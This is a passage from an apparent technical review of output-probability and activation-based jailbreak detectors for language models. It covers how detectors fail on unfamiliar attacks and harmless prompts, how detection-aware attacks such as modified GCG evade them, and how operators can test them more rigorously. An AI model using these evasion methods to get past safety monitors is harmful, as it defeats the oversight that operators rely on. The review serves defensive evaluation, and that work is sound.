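The 2.53% entry for PAP must be wrong, because shares of 25 test prompts can only be multiples of 4%. It probably belongs in the Adaptive row, where it would fit the other percentages. Either way, training on AutoDAN alone gave almost no protection against other attacks.

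A detector trained only on GCG prompts caught nearly all GCG prompts but no AutoDAN prompts. Both methods search for a prompt that makes an affirmative opening more likely, so attacks with the same objective can still produce different patterns in the output probabilities. On Vicuna-13B, for example, AutoDAN sharply raised first-token confidence, while GCG hardly changed it overall.

Candogan and colleagues conclude that to detect an attack, SPD needs training examples from the same family, but not of that attack itself. The results for PAIR and PAP support this, because both use a language model to write readable prompts, and SPD trained on PAIR caught 84% of PAP attacks. They consider the dependence on training data a minor drawback because retraining the SVM takes a few seconds. But the operator first has to discover a new family and collect working examples of it, and until then the monitor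 may miss nearly all attacks from that family.

Training a detector on more attacks can also make it worse at detecting some attacks. Adding GCG to the PAIR training set doubled detection of the Adaptive attack but lowered detection of PAIR by 12 percentage points and of PAP by 16. An operator who retrains a detector after each new attack should therefore retest it on all the earlier attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in a controlled experiment. They studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 stored harmless prompts and 800 stored malicious ones. On Llama-3-8B, MTK detected 0.2% of prompts from SAA, an attack that combines a template with an adversarial suffix. The researchers then replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts that resembled SAA but did not appear in the test. Detection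 of SAA rose to 100%, while average detection of the eleven other kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral-7B, the same replacement reduced average detection of the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of SAA. Replacing the 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts had little effect on Llama-3-8B, so the content of the new examples must have caused the change there.

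### Harmless prompts missing from the training data

A monitor can also wrongly flag harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind. Candogan and colleagues took the SVMs they had trained on AlpacaEval and QNLI and tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice reasoning questions from AI2-ARC and 2,000 coding prompts from CodeXGLUE. They then added 200 examples from each new set to the training data and tested again. The table gives the false positive rates.

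| | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-ARC | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CodeXGLUE | 0.2% | 0.15% | 67.6% | 8.6% |

On Vicuna, SPD flagged two thirds of the coding prompts when its training data included none. If a tenth of a service's traffic were code like this, code alone would add almost seven percentage points to the false positive rate. Adding coding prompts to the training data helped a great deal, but the resulting false positive rate of 8.6% is still far too high for automatic blocking. The added prompts also came from the same collection as the test prompts, so SPD might flag code in another language or style more often.

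MULI's results on new data show why an operator shouldn't judge a detector by a summary score alone. On LMSYS prompts, the area under MULI's precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, was 98.2% after training on LMSYS and 95.9% after training on ToxicChat. But at a 0.1% false positive rate, the version trained on ToxicChat caught less than half as many toxic prompts as the version trained on LMSYS. Hu and colleagues also tested both versions on a third dataset, which OpenAI had published to evaluate its moderation service. At the same false positive rate, MULI caught only about a quarter of the toxic prompts in that dataset (24.90% after training on ToxicChat and 25.86% after training on LMSYS), though this was still more than LlamaGuard (14.56%) or OpenAI's service (15.13%) caught.

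These comparisons hold the false positive rate fixed on the new data. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing that data, so the false positive rate may turn out quite different. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this for windowed perplexity and for four detectors that use a model's activations or gradients. They chose each threshold to flag 5% of 200 curated instructions from the Dolly dataset. At the same thresholds, windowed perplexity flagged 12.2–17.4% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat and MTK flagged 11.6–27.2%, depending on the model.

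Chance does not explain most of these increases. The researchers calculated that a false alarm rate of up to about 9% would be unsurprising when the threshold is set on only 200 prompts, and most of the results were higher. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false alarm rates above 5%. Setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms than setting it on Dolly, so the kind of prompt in the calibration set mattered as well as the number.

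Setting the threshold on real traffic controls false alarms but makes the detector miss many more attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak was 96.5% with the threshold set on Dolly and 57.0% with the one set on ToxicChat. For GCG, it fell from 92.9% to 42.9%, although that test had only 42 prompts. At a false positive rate of about 1%, MTK's average detection rate was 12.5%, even though its average AUC was high, at 0.935.

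The detection rate for one kind of attack can also change abruptly with the threshold. MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for SAA on Llama 2, but it caught only 11.4% of the prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The SAA prompts had similar scores, mostly just below the first threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch the rest. If a service's harmless traffic changes slightly from month to month, its detection rate could change just as much after each recalibration.

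### What else a detector may be recognising

A test that compares successful attacks with everyday questions cannot show which difference between them the detector uses. The attacks contain harmful requests, their text looks unusual, and the model's output probabilities may be more spread out when it answers them. The detector could use any of these differences to separate the two groups without detecting the adversarial suffix itself.

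Safety filters often flag harmless questions because single words suggest a harmful topic. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that words such as "bomb" in historical or medical discussions often caused false positives. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. MULI has similar problems. One of the harmless LMSYS prompts it scored highest asked for a love story about a disabled lesbian woman. Hu and colleagues note that they did not test whether the detector works equally well for different demographic groups.

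Phrasing can matter as much as topic. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained on models' activations relied on trigger words and on the typical form of an instruction. When the researchers tested one classifier on versions of AdvBench prompts that controlled for these patterns, its accuracy fell from 100% to 27.5%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, it fell from 99.3% to 25.5%.

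The risk of false alarms is even clearer in the entropy trends that Nikolenko and colleagues measured in intermediate layers. On Llama, the trends had an AUC of 0.09 for distinguishing harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark from harmless prompts written to resemble them, which means the harmless prompt looked more like an attack in 91% of pairs. They argue that this would cause few false alarms in normal use, because most users make routine requests. That may be true on average, but the false alarms would fall mainly on people with legitimate reasons to ask about sensitive subjects, such as nurses, novelists and security staff.

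Uncertainty about the answer is a particular problem for detectors that flag low confidence, such as FJD. In a study of hallucination, or false answers by a model, Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used the entropy $H$ of the 100 most likely tokens at the first word of the actual answer, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

This score is 1 when the model is certain of the token and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. Gabriel and Wang tested it on three open models with 7–8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections. Correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.820. On the harder collection, where the models answered 19–27% of questions correctly, the AUC was 0.875.

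A monitor that flags low confidence might therefore flag many obscure factual questions. The two measures differ because Gabriel and Wang skip openings such as "Answer:", while FJD uses the first token and adds an instruction to the prompt. FJD could avoid these false alarms if the model begins every factual reply with the same phrase. An operator can check by running the monitor on questions the model often gets wrong.

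### Separating the explanations

An operator can tell these explanations apart by testing harmful and harmless requests with nothing added, with a random string, and with an optimised suffix. The next table shows which of the six combinations an ideal detector of each kind would flag. The last column describes a detector that responds only when a suffix has overcome the model's tendency to refuse.

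| Prompt | Harmful topic | Strange text | Optimised suffix | Overcome refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | flag | – | – | – |
| Harmful request, random string | flag | flag | – | – |
| Harmful request, optimised suffix | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Harmless request | – | – | – | – |
| Harmless request, random string | – | flag | – | – |
| Harmless request, optimised suffix | – | flag | flag | – |

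The usual test includes only the third and fourth rows, where all four detectors give the same result. Adding harmful requests without a suffix identifies the first kind of detector, and adding harmless requests with random strings identifies the second. Harmless requests with an optimised suffix then distinguish the last two. The random strings should have the same length and roughly the same perplexity as the real suffixes, or a detector could separate them by length or perplexity instead.

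Tehabsim and colleagues compared harmful requests with and without adversarial suffixes. They added suffixes from SAA to 850 harmful requests without optimising the suffixes again for these new requests. The table shows the share of requests that MTK flagged at a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Model | With the suffix | Without the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 96.9% |
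| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% |

On the two Llama models, MTK detected the harmful request, but adding the suffix hid it. A suffix detector should do the opposite. MTK uses activations, so this result doesn't show how output probabilities behave. But a similar reversal is plausible for any monitor that mainly measures a model's inclination to refuse, because an adversarial suffix reduces that inclination.

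Among detectors that use output probabilities, SENTRY has been tested in a related way, with jailbreak templates instead of suffixes. On Llama 2, adding the template to harmful requests greatly raised their scores. The harmful topic cannot explain the increase, because the requests were the same with and without the template, but the template's strange text still could.

SPD's test sets contain none of the control prompts, but Candogan and colleagues showed that an affirmative opening alone does not trigger SPD, since telling Vicuna to begin with "Sure, here is" reduced the false alarms. The transfer results also suggest that the harmful topic is not the main cue. The GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts all contain harmful requests from the same collections, yet SPD trained on GCG flagged none of the AutoDAN prompts and only 5.33% of the PAIR prompts.

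SPD may be detecting strange text rather than attacks. A detector of garbled input would catch GCG and miss AutoDAN, and it might well flag computer code, as SPD did on Vicuna. However, SPD trained on GCG also caught 36% of PAP prompts, which are readable. Running SPD on harmless requests with random strings added would settle the question with little computation, because the operator wouldn't have to search for suffixes.

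Harmless requests with an optimised suffix take more work to create. The simplest approach is to append suffixes from existing attacks to ordinary questions, but a suffix can lose its effect on a new request, and that alone might explain why a detector doesn't flag the prompt. The alternative is to optimise a new suffix for a harmless goal. *TRAP* (2024) shows that this is possible, with suffixes that make a Llama chat model answer with a number chosen in advance. An operator could use the same approach to make an affirmative opening more likely on a harmless request that the model would otherwise answer differently.

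Whether an alert on such a prompt is a false alarm depends on the monitor's purpose. It is one if the operator wants to block harmful replies. But an ordinary user is very unlikely to type an optimised suffix, so the alert could help identify people who are testing attacks.

### A test protocol

The operator should train the detector on all but one family of attacks, measure detection on the omitted family, and repeat this for each family. Within a family, the training and test sets should share no suffixes, templates or harmful requests. The operator should report results for each family separately, because an average can hide a detection rate close to zero.

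Successful and failed attacks also need separate results, and telling them apart takes some care. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. Operators who rely on such labels should check a sample by hand.

The harmless prompts should include several domains that have caused trouble before:

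- everyday instructions and obscure factual questions;
- code, mathematics and text in several languages;
- long documents and prompts of only a few words;
- fiction, and questions about crime, medicine or history that contain alarming words.

The test should also include the six combinations of request and ending, and a sample of the service's own traffic. The operator should check whether the score simply follows prompt length. Gabriel and Wang made a similar check on answer length and found that it correlated weakly with confidence. On the harder collection, the correlation nearly disappeared once they controlled for whether the answers were correct.

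The operator sets the threshold on one sample of real harmless traffic and measures the false positive rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend a target of 1% and keep 5% for comparison with earlier papers. Even 1% is too high for a large service, which should also report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Setting a threshold for such low rates requires a large calibration sample. Among 200 harmless prompts, only two lie above a threshold set at 1%, so one odd prompt can move the threshold considerably.

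Every rate needs a confidence interval. SPD detected 21 of 25 PAP prompts, a rate of 84% with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 95%. If a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If a test set mixes domains in different proportions from the live service, each domain needs its own rate, which the operator can weight by that domain's share of live traffic.

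The operator can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in an AUC or in a comparison of two detectors. This method repeatedly draws new test sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Gabriel and Wang used it to compare their score with a method that needs more computation. Their score had the higher AUC in all six cases, but the difference was significant in only three. The operator should resample prompts that share a suffix as a group, because 100 prompts built from ten suffixes provide less evidence than 100 separate attacks. The resulting confidence interval still covers only the kinds of attack in the test and does not indicate how the monitor will perform on a new family.

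The choice of training examples also adds variation, so the operator should train the detector several times on different samples. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which changed the stored examples, among other things. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across the seeds, while the average AUC barely changed. The range was the same when they changed only the stored examples. The seed in MTK's published settings gave the highest average AUC on three of the four models and the second highest on the fourth, so a single run with those settings would make the detector look better than it usually is.

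## Testing against an attacker who knows about the monitor

Nearly all the attacks tested so far were designed only to jailbreak the model. A detection-aware attack must also keep the monitor's score on the harmless side of the threshold. An operator who expects such attacks needs to know whether any suffix can do both.

### Why ordinary attacks are weak evidence

GCG selects suffixes that make an affirmative opening more likely. Any other change in the output probabilities is a side effect, and some suffixes may work without it. An ordinary search doesn't favour these suffixes, so a test set of ordinary attacks may contain none of them.

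Image recognition provides a clear example, in which an attacker alters an image slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors of such images. One relied on a statistical difference between real and altered pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in the real pictures and which ordinary attacks happened to change. An attacker who knew this could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. The difference did not exist in a set of small colour photographs.

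The detectors were tested against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know the detector exists, the second knows how the defender trained it but doesn't have the trained detector, and the third knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. Almost all the detection rates in the previous sections are for the first kind of attacker.

A detection-aware attack can succeed less often at jailbreaking and still be more dangerous. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* measures the share of attempts that both jailbreak the model and escape detection:

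$$\text{evasion rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times (1 - \text{true positive rate}).$$

Suppose an ordinary attack jailbreaks the model 90% of the time and the monitor catches 99% of these jailbreaks. The evasion rate, the share of attacks that jailbreak the model without being caught, is 0.9%. If a detection-aware attack works only 40% of the time but the monitor catches just 10% of the jailbreaks, the evasion rate is 36%, or 40 times as high. Multiplying the attack's success rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the exact evasion rate only if the miss rate is measured on successful attacks, or if success and detection are independent.

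### The attack on FJD

Chen and colleagues attacked their own detector, FJD, on Vicuna-7B. They used a version of GCG that optimises the suffix with FJD in place, and they also transferred suffixes optimised on two other models. The table compares FJD's AUC on these attacks with its AUC on ordinary ones.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | AUC |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.796 |
| Cipher | 0.863 |
| Handwritten (two groups) | 0.794–0.805 |
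| Ordinary GCG | 0.725 |
| Detection-aware, full access | 0.476 |
| Detection-aware, transferred from Llama 2 | 0.902 |
| Detection-aware, transferred from Guanaco | 0.889 |

The detection-aware attack, which had full access to the model and the detector, made FJD no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues compare this result with the AUCs for AutoDAN, cipher and handwritten attacks, but ordinary GCG is a fairer baseline because the detection-aware attack is a version of it. FJD was already poor at detecting GCG on this model, so the attack had less detection ability to defeat than it would have had on Llama2-7B.

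This result is unsurprising because FJD flags low first-token confidence, and a model that is almost certain to comply has high confidence. An attacker could therefore, in principle, make the model comply and evade detection at the same time.

FJD detected the transferred suffixes better than any of the ordinary attacks in the table. A suffix optimised on another model may split Vicuna's output probability between refusing and complying, which would lower its confidence. If so, some of these suffixes may not have jailbroken Vicuna, and detecting the failed ones would add little protection. The comparison includes no success rates that would show how many failed.

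Chen and colleagues argue that attackers in practice usually have to rely on transfer. This argument is reasonable for closed models, but not for open-weight models such as Vicuna.

### The attack on SPD

Candogan and colleagues obtained the opposite result on Llama 2. They gave GCG a second goal of keeping the KL divergence between the output and the average output for harmless prompts low. In the example they plot, ordinary GCG succeeded at step 25 while the divergence rose. With the second goal, both the divergence and the loss on the affirmative opening fell at first, then began to oscillate after about 200 steps. The search had not succeeded after 500 steps.

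They report the same outcome for every harmful request in their dataset, using two random seeds. Ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 20–300 steps, while the constrained version never succeeded within 500. Even with only two seeds, bad luck is an unlikely explanation for failure on every request, so this particular search evidently does not work on Llama 2 within 500 steps.

It is less clear that the failure has much to do with SPD. The constraint concerned the distance from an average output, not the score that SPD's classifier gives. These are the ranges that Candogan and colleagues report:

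| | Divergence from the harmless average | Loss on the affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 0.03–0.62 | – |
| Ordinary GCG | 0.2–0.5 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Constrained GCG | 0.1–0.5 | 0.7–3.1 |

The divergences for ordinary GCG all lie inside the range for harmless prompts. A divergence threshold that flagged no harmless prompts would therefore catch none of these attacks. SPD catches 99.75% of GCG prompts on Llama 2, so it must use differences that the divergence doesn't capture.

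An average can also be a poor model of a harmless output. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "The" and "Here". Half of harmless requests give them logits of 10 and 0, and the other half give 0 and 10. The average logits are 5 and 5, so the average output gives each token a probability of 0.5. Every real harmless output has a divergence of about 0.69 from this average, while an output that split probability equally between the two tokens would have a divergence of zero. Pushing an attack towards such an average would increase first-token uncertainty, which Candogan and colleagues associate with attacks.

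The constraint may have been harder to satisfy than the detector was to evade, because an attacker only has to reach some point that the SVM classifies as harmless, not the average of all harmless outputs. Candogan and colleagues do not report how SPD scored the suffixes from the constrained search.

They suggest that the search failed because a harmful answer is inherently unnatural for the model, and forcing it to look natural is "quite challenging, if not impossible". This is plausible for a model with strong safety training, where a suffix has to overcome a large refusal–affirmation gap and may leave traces of the refusal in the probabilities. But SPD doesn't check which tokens are likely, and it hardly ever flagged harmless prompts that told Vicuna to begin with "Sure, here is". So an output can open affirmatively and still have features that look harmless. Nobody has shown whether a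 suffix can produce such an output in response to a harmful request.

### Why the two results don't conflict

The two experiments differ in the model, the detector and what the researchers measured:

| | Chen and colleagues | Candogan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | FJD | SPD |
| Model | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 |
| Attack success under the added goal | Not in the comparison | None within 500 steps |
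| Detection of the resulting suffixes | AUC of 0.476 | Not reported |

Calculating an evasion rate requires both of the last two rows, and each experiment provides only one. The choice of model may also explain much of the contrast. Vicuna-7B is much easier to jailbreak than Llama 2, so an attacker can more easily pursue a second goal on it. Testing FJD on Llama 2 and SPD on Vicuna would separate the detector's effect from the model's. Vicuna would be a harder test for SPD, which is already less accurate on that model against ordinary attacks.

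One successful evasion shows that evasion is possible, but a failed search shows only that this search, with this objective and this many steps, did not find an evading suffix. One may still exist, and there are far too many possible suffixes to rule that out by trying them all.

Carlini and Wagner describe a case in which a weak first attack made a detector of altered images look moderately robust. The detector switched off random parts of the classifier, repeated the prediction many times and flagged images on which the predictions varied. It caught 60% of the altered images in their first attack. They then found that the attack's objective was badly suited to the optimisation method. With a different objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

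### The wider record

None of the ten image detectors withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The detector based on varying predictions did best. On colour photographs, attackers had to alter the image five times as much to evade it, although people still couldn't see the changes.

Another of the ten detectors, like SPD, used a radial basis function kernel, which it applied to activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. It detected ordinary attacks on handwritten digits, and to evade it an attacker had to alter the images nearly twice as much, enough for people to start noticing. On colour photographs it failed to detect even ordinary attacks.

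These results carry over only partly to language models. An attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts and follow the gradient closely, but has to change a suffix one whole token at a time, which makes the search harder. But the suffix can be any string unless another filter checks the text, while an altered image has to look the same as the original.

The largest test on language models suggests that the difference gives defenders little protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Four of the defences were separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the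 time against the fourth. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks, so adding a perplexity filter may not protect a weak output-side monitor.

None of the 12 defences reads the reply's token probabilities, so the study is indirect evidence about FJD and SPD. It also tested each defence with the attack judged most likely to work, and warns that the rates aren't comparable between defences.

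"The Attacker Moves Second" describes gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommends methods that work directly on the text. Candogan and colleagues used only a gradient-based search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of defences and scenarios, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A monitor that withstands GCG, a gradient-based attack, may therefore fail against a person with time to experiment.

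### Tests of related detectors in 2026

Detectors that read activations are closely related to SPD and FJD, because the model computes its output probabilities from its final activations. A suffix that produced the same final activations as a harmless prompt would also produce the same probabilities. But a suffix could match a harmless prompt on SPD's features without matching its final activations, because those features discard much of the information. In principle, evading a monitor of probabilities should therefore be no harder than evading an equally good monitor of the final activations.

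HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations with a vector derived from refusal words such as "Sorry". *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested it against a version of GCG aimed at both the model and the detector, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The attack jailbroke Llama 2 81% of the time and Vicuna-7B 90% of the time. HiddenDetect caught almost none of the attacks, with evasion rates of 78% for Llama 2 and 90% for Vicuna-7B.

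The same paper reports that its own detector, MTK, still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it on Vicuna-7B. But in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK missed nearly all harmful requests to Vicuna with suffixes from SAA, a simpler attack that wasn't designed to evade it. The 85% figure therefore applies only to the one evasive attack tested and is not a lower limit on MTK's detection rate.

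JBShield's history parallels the SPD experiment even more closely. JBShield looks for two patterns in the activations, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking, and flags a prompt if both are strong. Its designers tested it against a version of GCG modified to weaken the harmful pattern and reported that no attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) redesigned the attack in several stages, learning from each failure. The final version succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations of the detector, and 53.4% in the attacker's best case.

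Derya and Sunar then built their own detector, which compares activations with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. Their strongest attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's goals, since the suffix has to suppress refusal to jailbreak the model but preserve the normal pattern of refusal signals to avoid detection. This conflict is a better reason to expect robustness than a high detection rate on ordinary attacks. But the detector's designers measured the 7% themselves, as JBShield's designers did with their 0%.

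The SPD paper doesn't claim that the number of features protects its detector. SPD's 250 features may make it harder to evade than FJD, which uses a single number. But other researchers have evaded detectors that used thousands of dimensions of a model's activations, so having many features doesn't guarantee protection.

Among detectors that use output probabilities, SelfGrader has also withstood an attempt to manipulate it, though probably a weak one. Zhang and colleagues call an attacker "adaptive" if they refine a prompt over several rounds, possibly using earlier replies. Such an attacker adapts to the model but doesn't necessarily optimise against the detector's score, so the meaning of "adaptive" needs checking in any paper.

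### Keeping the detector secret

Chen and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access can defeat FJD, and suggest hiding the detection method from attackers. But the attackers in their transfer tests knew about FJD and had no access to Vicuna, so the results are evidence for keeping the model's weights private, not for keeping the detector secret.

Ordinary GCG is a better guide to what secrecy can achieve, because it represents an attacker who has Vicuna's weights but doesn't know about FJD. FJD's AUC against it was 0.725. Keeping FJD completely secret would therefore raise its AUC from 0.476 to about that level, which is still too low for a useful monitor.

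Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. One of the defences they tested, MELON, looks for prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different instruction, which the attacker isn't supposed to know. Their search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76% of the time without any.

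The operator of a published detector can hide only the details, such as the trained classifier, the threshold and the exact wording of an instruction. An attacker can often build a substitute detector. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training two detectors, each on half of a set of training images. Altered images that evaded one detector also evaded the other 84% of the time, and 98% when the alterations were stronger.

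Candogan and colleagues have published SPD's code and data. On Llama 2, SPD needs so few attacks to train on that an attacker who trained their own version would probably end up with a classifier similar to the operator's, even with a different training set.

Blocking a reply also reveals to the attacker that the prompt triggered something, and the attacker can then try another. An interface that returns log-probabilities reveals even more. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search the score and decision of each text classifier it attacked, so a monitor whose operator returns neither should be somewhat harder to evade than those results suggest.

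Varying the detector at random may be more useful than hiding a fixed one. Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising approach they tested, because an attacker had to find an image that worked under many random settings at once. An FJD operator could choose the affirmative instruction at random for each request. Chen and colleagues found that different instructions gave similar AUCs, but that doesn't show whether a suffix that evades FJD with one instruction would also evade it with the others. An operator would have to measure this before relying on randomisation.

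Secrecy also makes a monitor harder to check. Seven of the ten image detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. An operator can keep the trained parameters private and still give outside testers full access under an agreement. The detection rate those testers measure is the one to plan with, and any protection from secrecy is extra.

### What a convincing test would include

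The attack has to target the detector's actual decision, not a stand-in such as the distance from an average output. Before drawing conclusions from a failed attack, the testers should check that their search can jailbreak the model without the monitor, and that it can lower the monitor's score when it doesn't have to jailbreak the model. If the search fails either check, its failure to do both at once is only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

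Testers should report the attack success rate, the true positive rate on successful attacks and the evasion rate, all at a fixed false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend 1%. The tests should cover at least one model on which ordinary attacks succeed easily, use more than one kind of search, and allow much more computation than an ordinary attack needs. Some of the testers should know how the monitor works.

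If none of 300 detection-aware attempts succeeds, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of about 1% for that attack's evasion rate. The limit doesn't apply to new attacks, so the operator should repeat the test when a stronger one appears, preferably with testers who did not design the detector.

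## Running the monitor on a deployed model

Before choosing a detector, an operator has to find out which probabilities are available. A company that runs the model can read the whole output distribution at every position. A customer who uses the model through an API gets only what the provider returns, which for several of the newest commercial models is just the text.

### Which APIs return log-probabilities

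OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the other models in the GPT-6 family support them only when the developer sets reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol does not have that setting, so only GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return log-probabilities.

Google added log-probabilities for its Gemini models to its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, 2025), but developers have since reported losing them on newer models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer wrote that Vertex AI had begun rejecting requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews that had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, reported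 getting no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* describes the log-probability field as always empty for Claude models. That page covers requests sent with OpenAI's software library, not those sent through Anthropic's own API.

APIs that return log-probabilities seem to limit them to about 20 tokens per position. The documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 for Gemini. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for 20 tokens from OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano.

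OpenAI's API can also return a refusal in a separate format. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, this format has a field for the explanation but none for log-probabilities. A customer may therefore get no log-probabilities for some refused requests, which makes it harder to test how the monitor treats them.

A customer without access to log-probabilities could score the prompt on an open-weight model instead. Hu and colleagues suggest running MULI on a separate model when the main one has lost its safety training or is under attack, though this takes extra computation. The separate model would still receive the harmful request, but its probabilities might hardly change in response to a suffix optimised for another model.

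*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that public log-probabilities also help attackers search for suffixes, so a provider may prefer to monitor log-probabilities without publishing them.

### What SPD loses with five tokens per position

When Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on OpenAI's models, the API returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. They made up for some of the missing information by using 25 positions instead of five, which gives 125 features per prompt instead of 250. They also tried this version on the two open models they had full access to.

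| Model | Attacks detected, full access | Attacks detected, five tokens | False positives, full access | False positives, five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna | 93.7% | 78.9% | 11.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 87.2% | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | – | 85.0% | – | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 91.2% | – | 13.3% |

Five tokens were enough for SPD to detect attacks on Llama 2, where attacks and harmless prompts lie far apart. On Vicuna, SPD missed more than three times as many attacks with five tokens as with full access.

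The averages for OpenAI's models hide large differences between attacks. On GPT-3.5, SPD caught 98% of AutoDAN prompts but only 71% of GCG prompts. On GPT-4, it caught all 25 AutoDAN prompts but only nine of 15 GCG prompts (60%), using a classifier trained on nine GCG prompts and six AutoDAN prompts. On GPT-4o-mini, it caught 96% of GCG prompts and 71% of PAIR prompts. SmoothLLM's best version caught all 15 GCG prompts on GPT-4 and flagged at most 2% of harmless prompts, though it caught only 16% of AutoDAN prompts.

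Part of the loss may be avoidable. Candogan and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the five available logits alone, which makes the five add up to 1 and hides the total probability of all other tokens. If an API returns log-probabilities based on the whole vocabulary, an operator can use them without rescaling. For example, top-five probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 leave 0.10 for all the other tokens, which can be used as another feature. Requesting the top 20 tokens should also help, since SPD's detection on Vicuna was considerably worse with fewer than 20.

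If the monitor uses 25 positions, an operator who wants to block attacks has to hold back the first 25 tokens of every reply. The newest model in these tests, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. Current models may refuse more firmly or open their replies differently, so an operator would have to measure these rates again, which requires access to the models' log-probabilities.

### Models that reason before they answer

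A reasoning model's first token begins its thinking and is often a neutral word such as "Okay". The tokens that determine whether the model refuses may come hundreds of positions later.

An entropy monitor that checks only the start of a model's reasoning or the start of its answer can miss uncertainty about whether the model will refuse. Suppose a model reasons about an attacked prompt, then refuses in 70% of runs and gives a harmful answer in the other 30%. If every run begins with "Okay", the entropy of the first token is zero. By the end of the reasoning, each run has settled on an outcome, so nearly all the probability for the answer's first token is on either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the entropy there is also close to zero. The uncertainty between the two outcomes is 0.61 nats, but it appears only where the runs diverge during the reasoning.

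Some results from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. The models in *ShallowDefend* differed from their untrained versions throughout the written assessment that precedes the answer. SENTRY caught a smaller share of attacks on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B than on the four Llama chat models, but this is weak evidence because safety training and attack templates also differed between the models.

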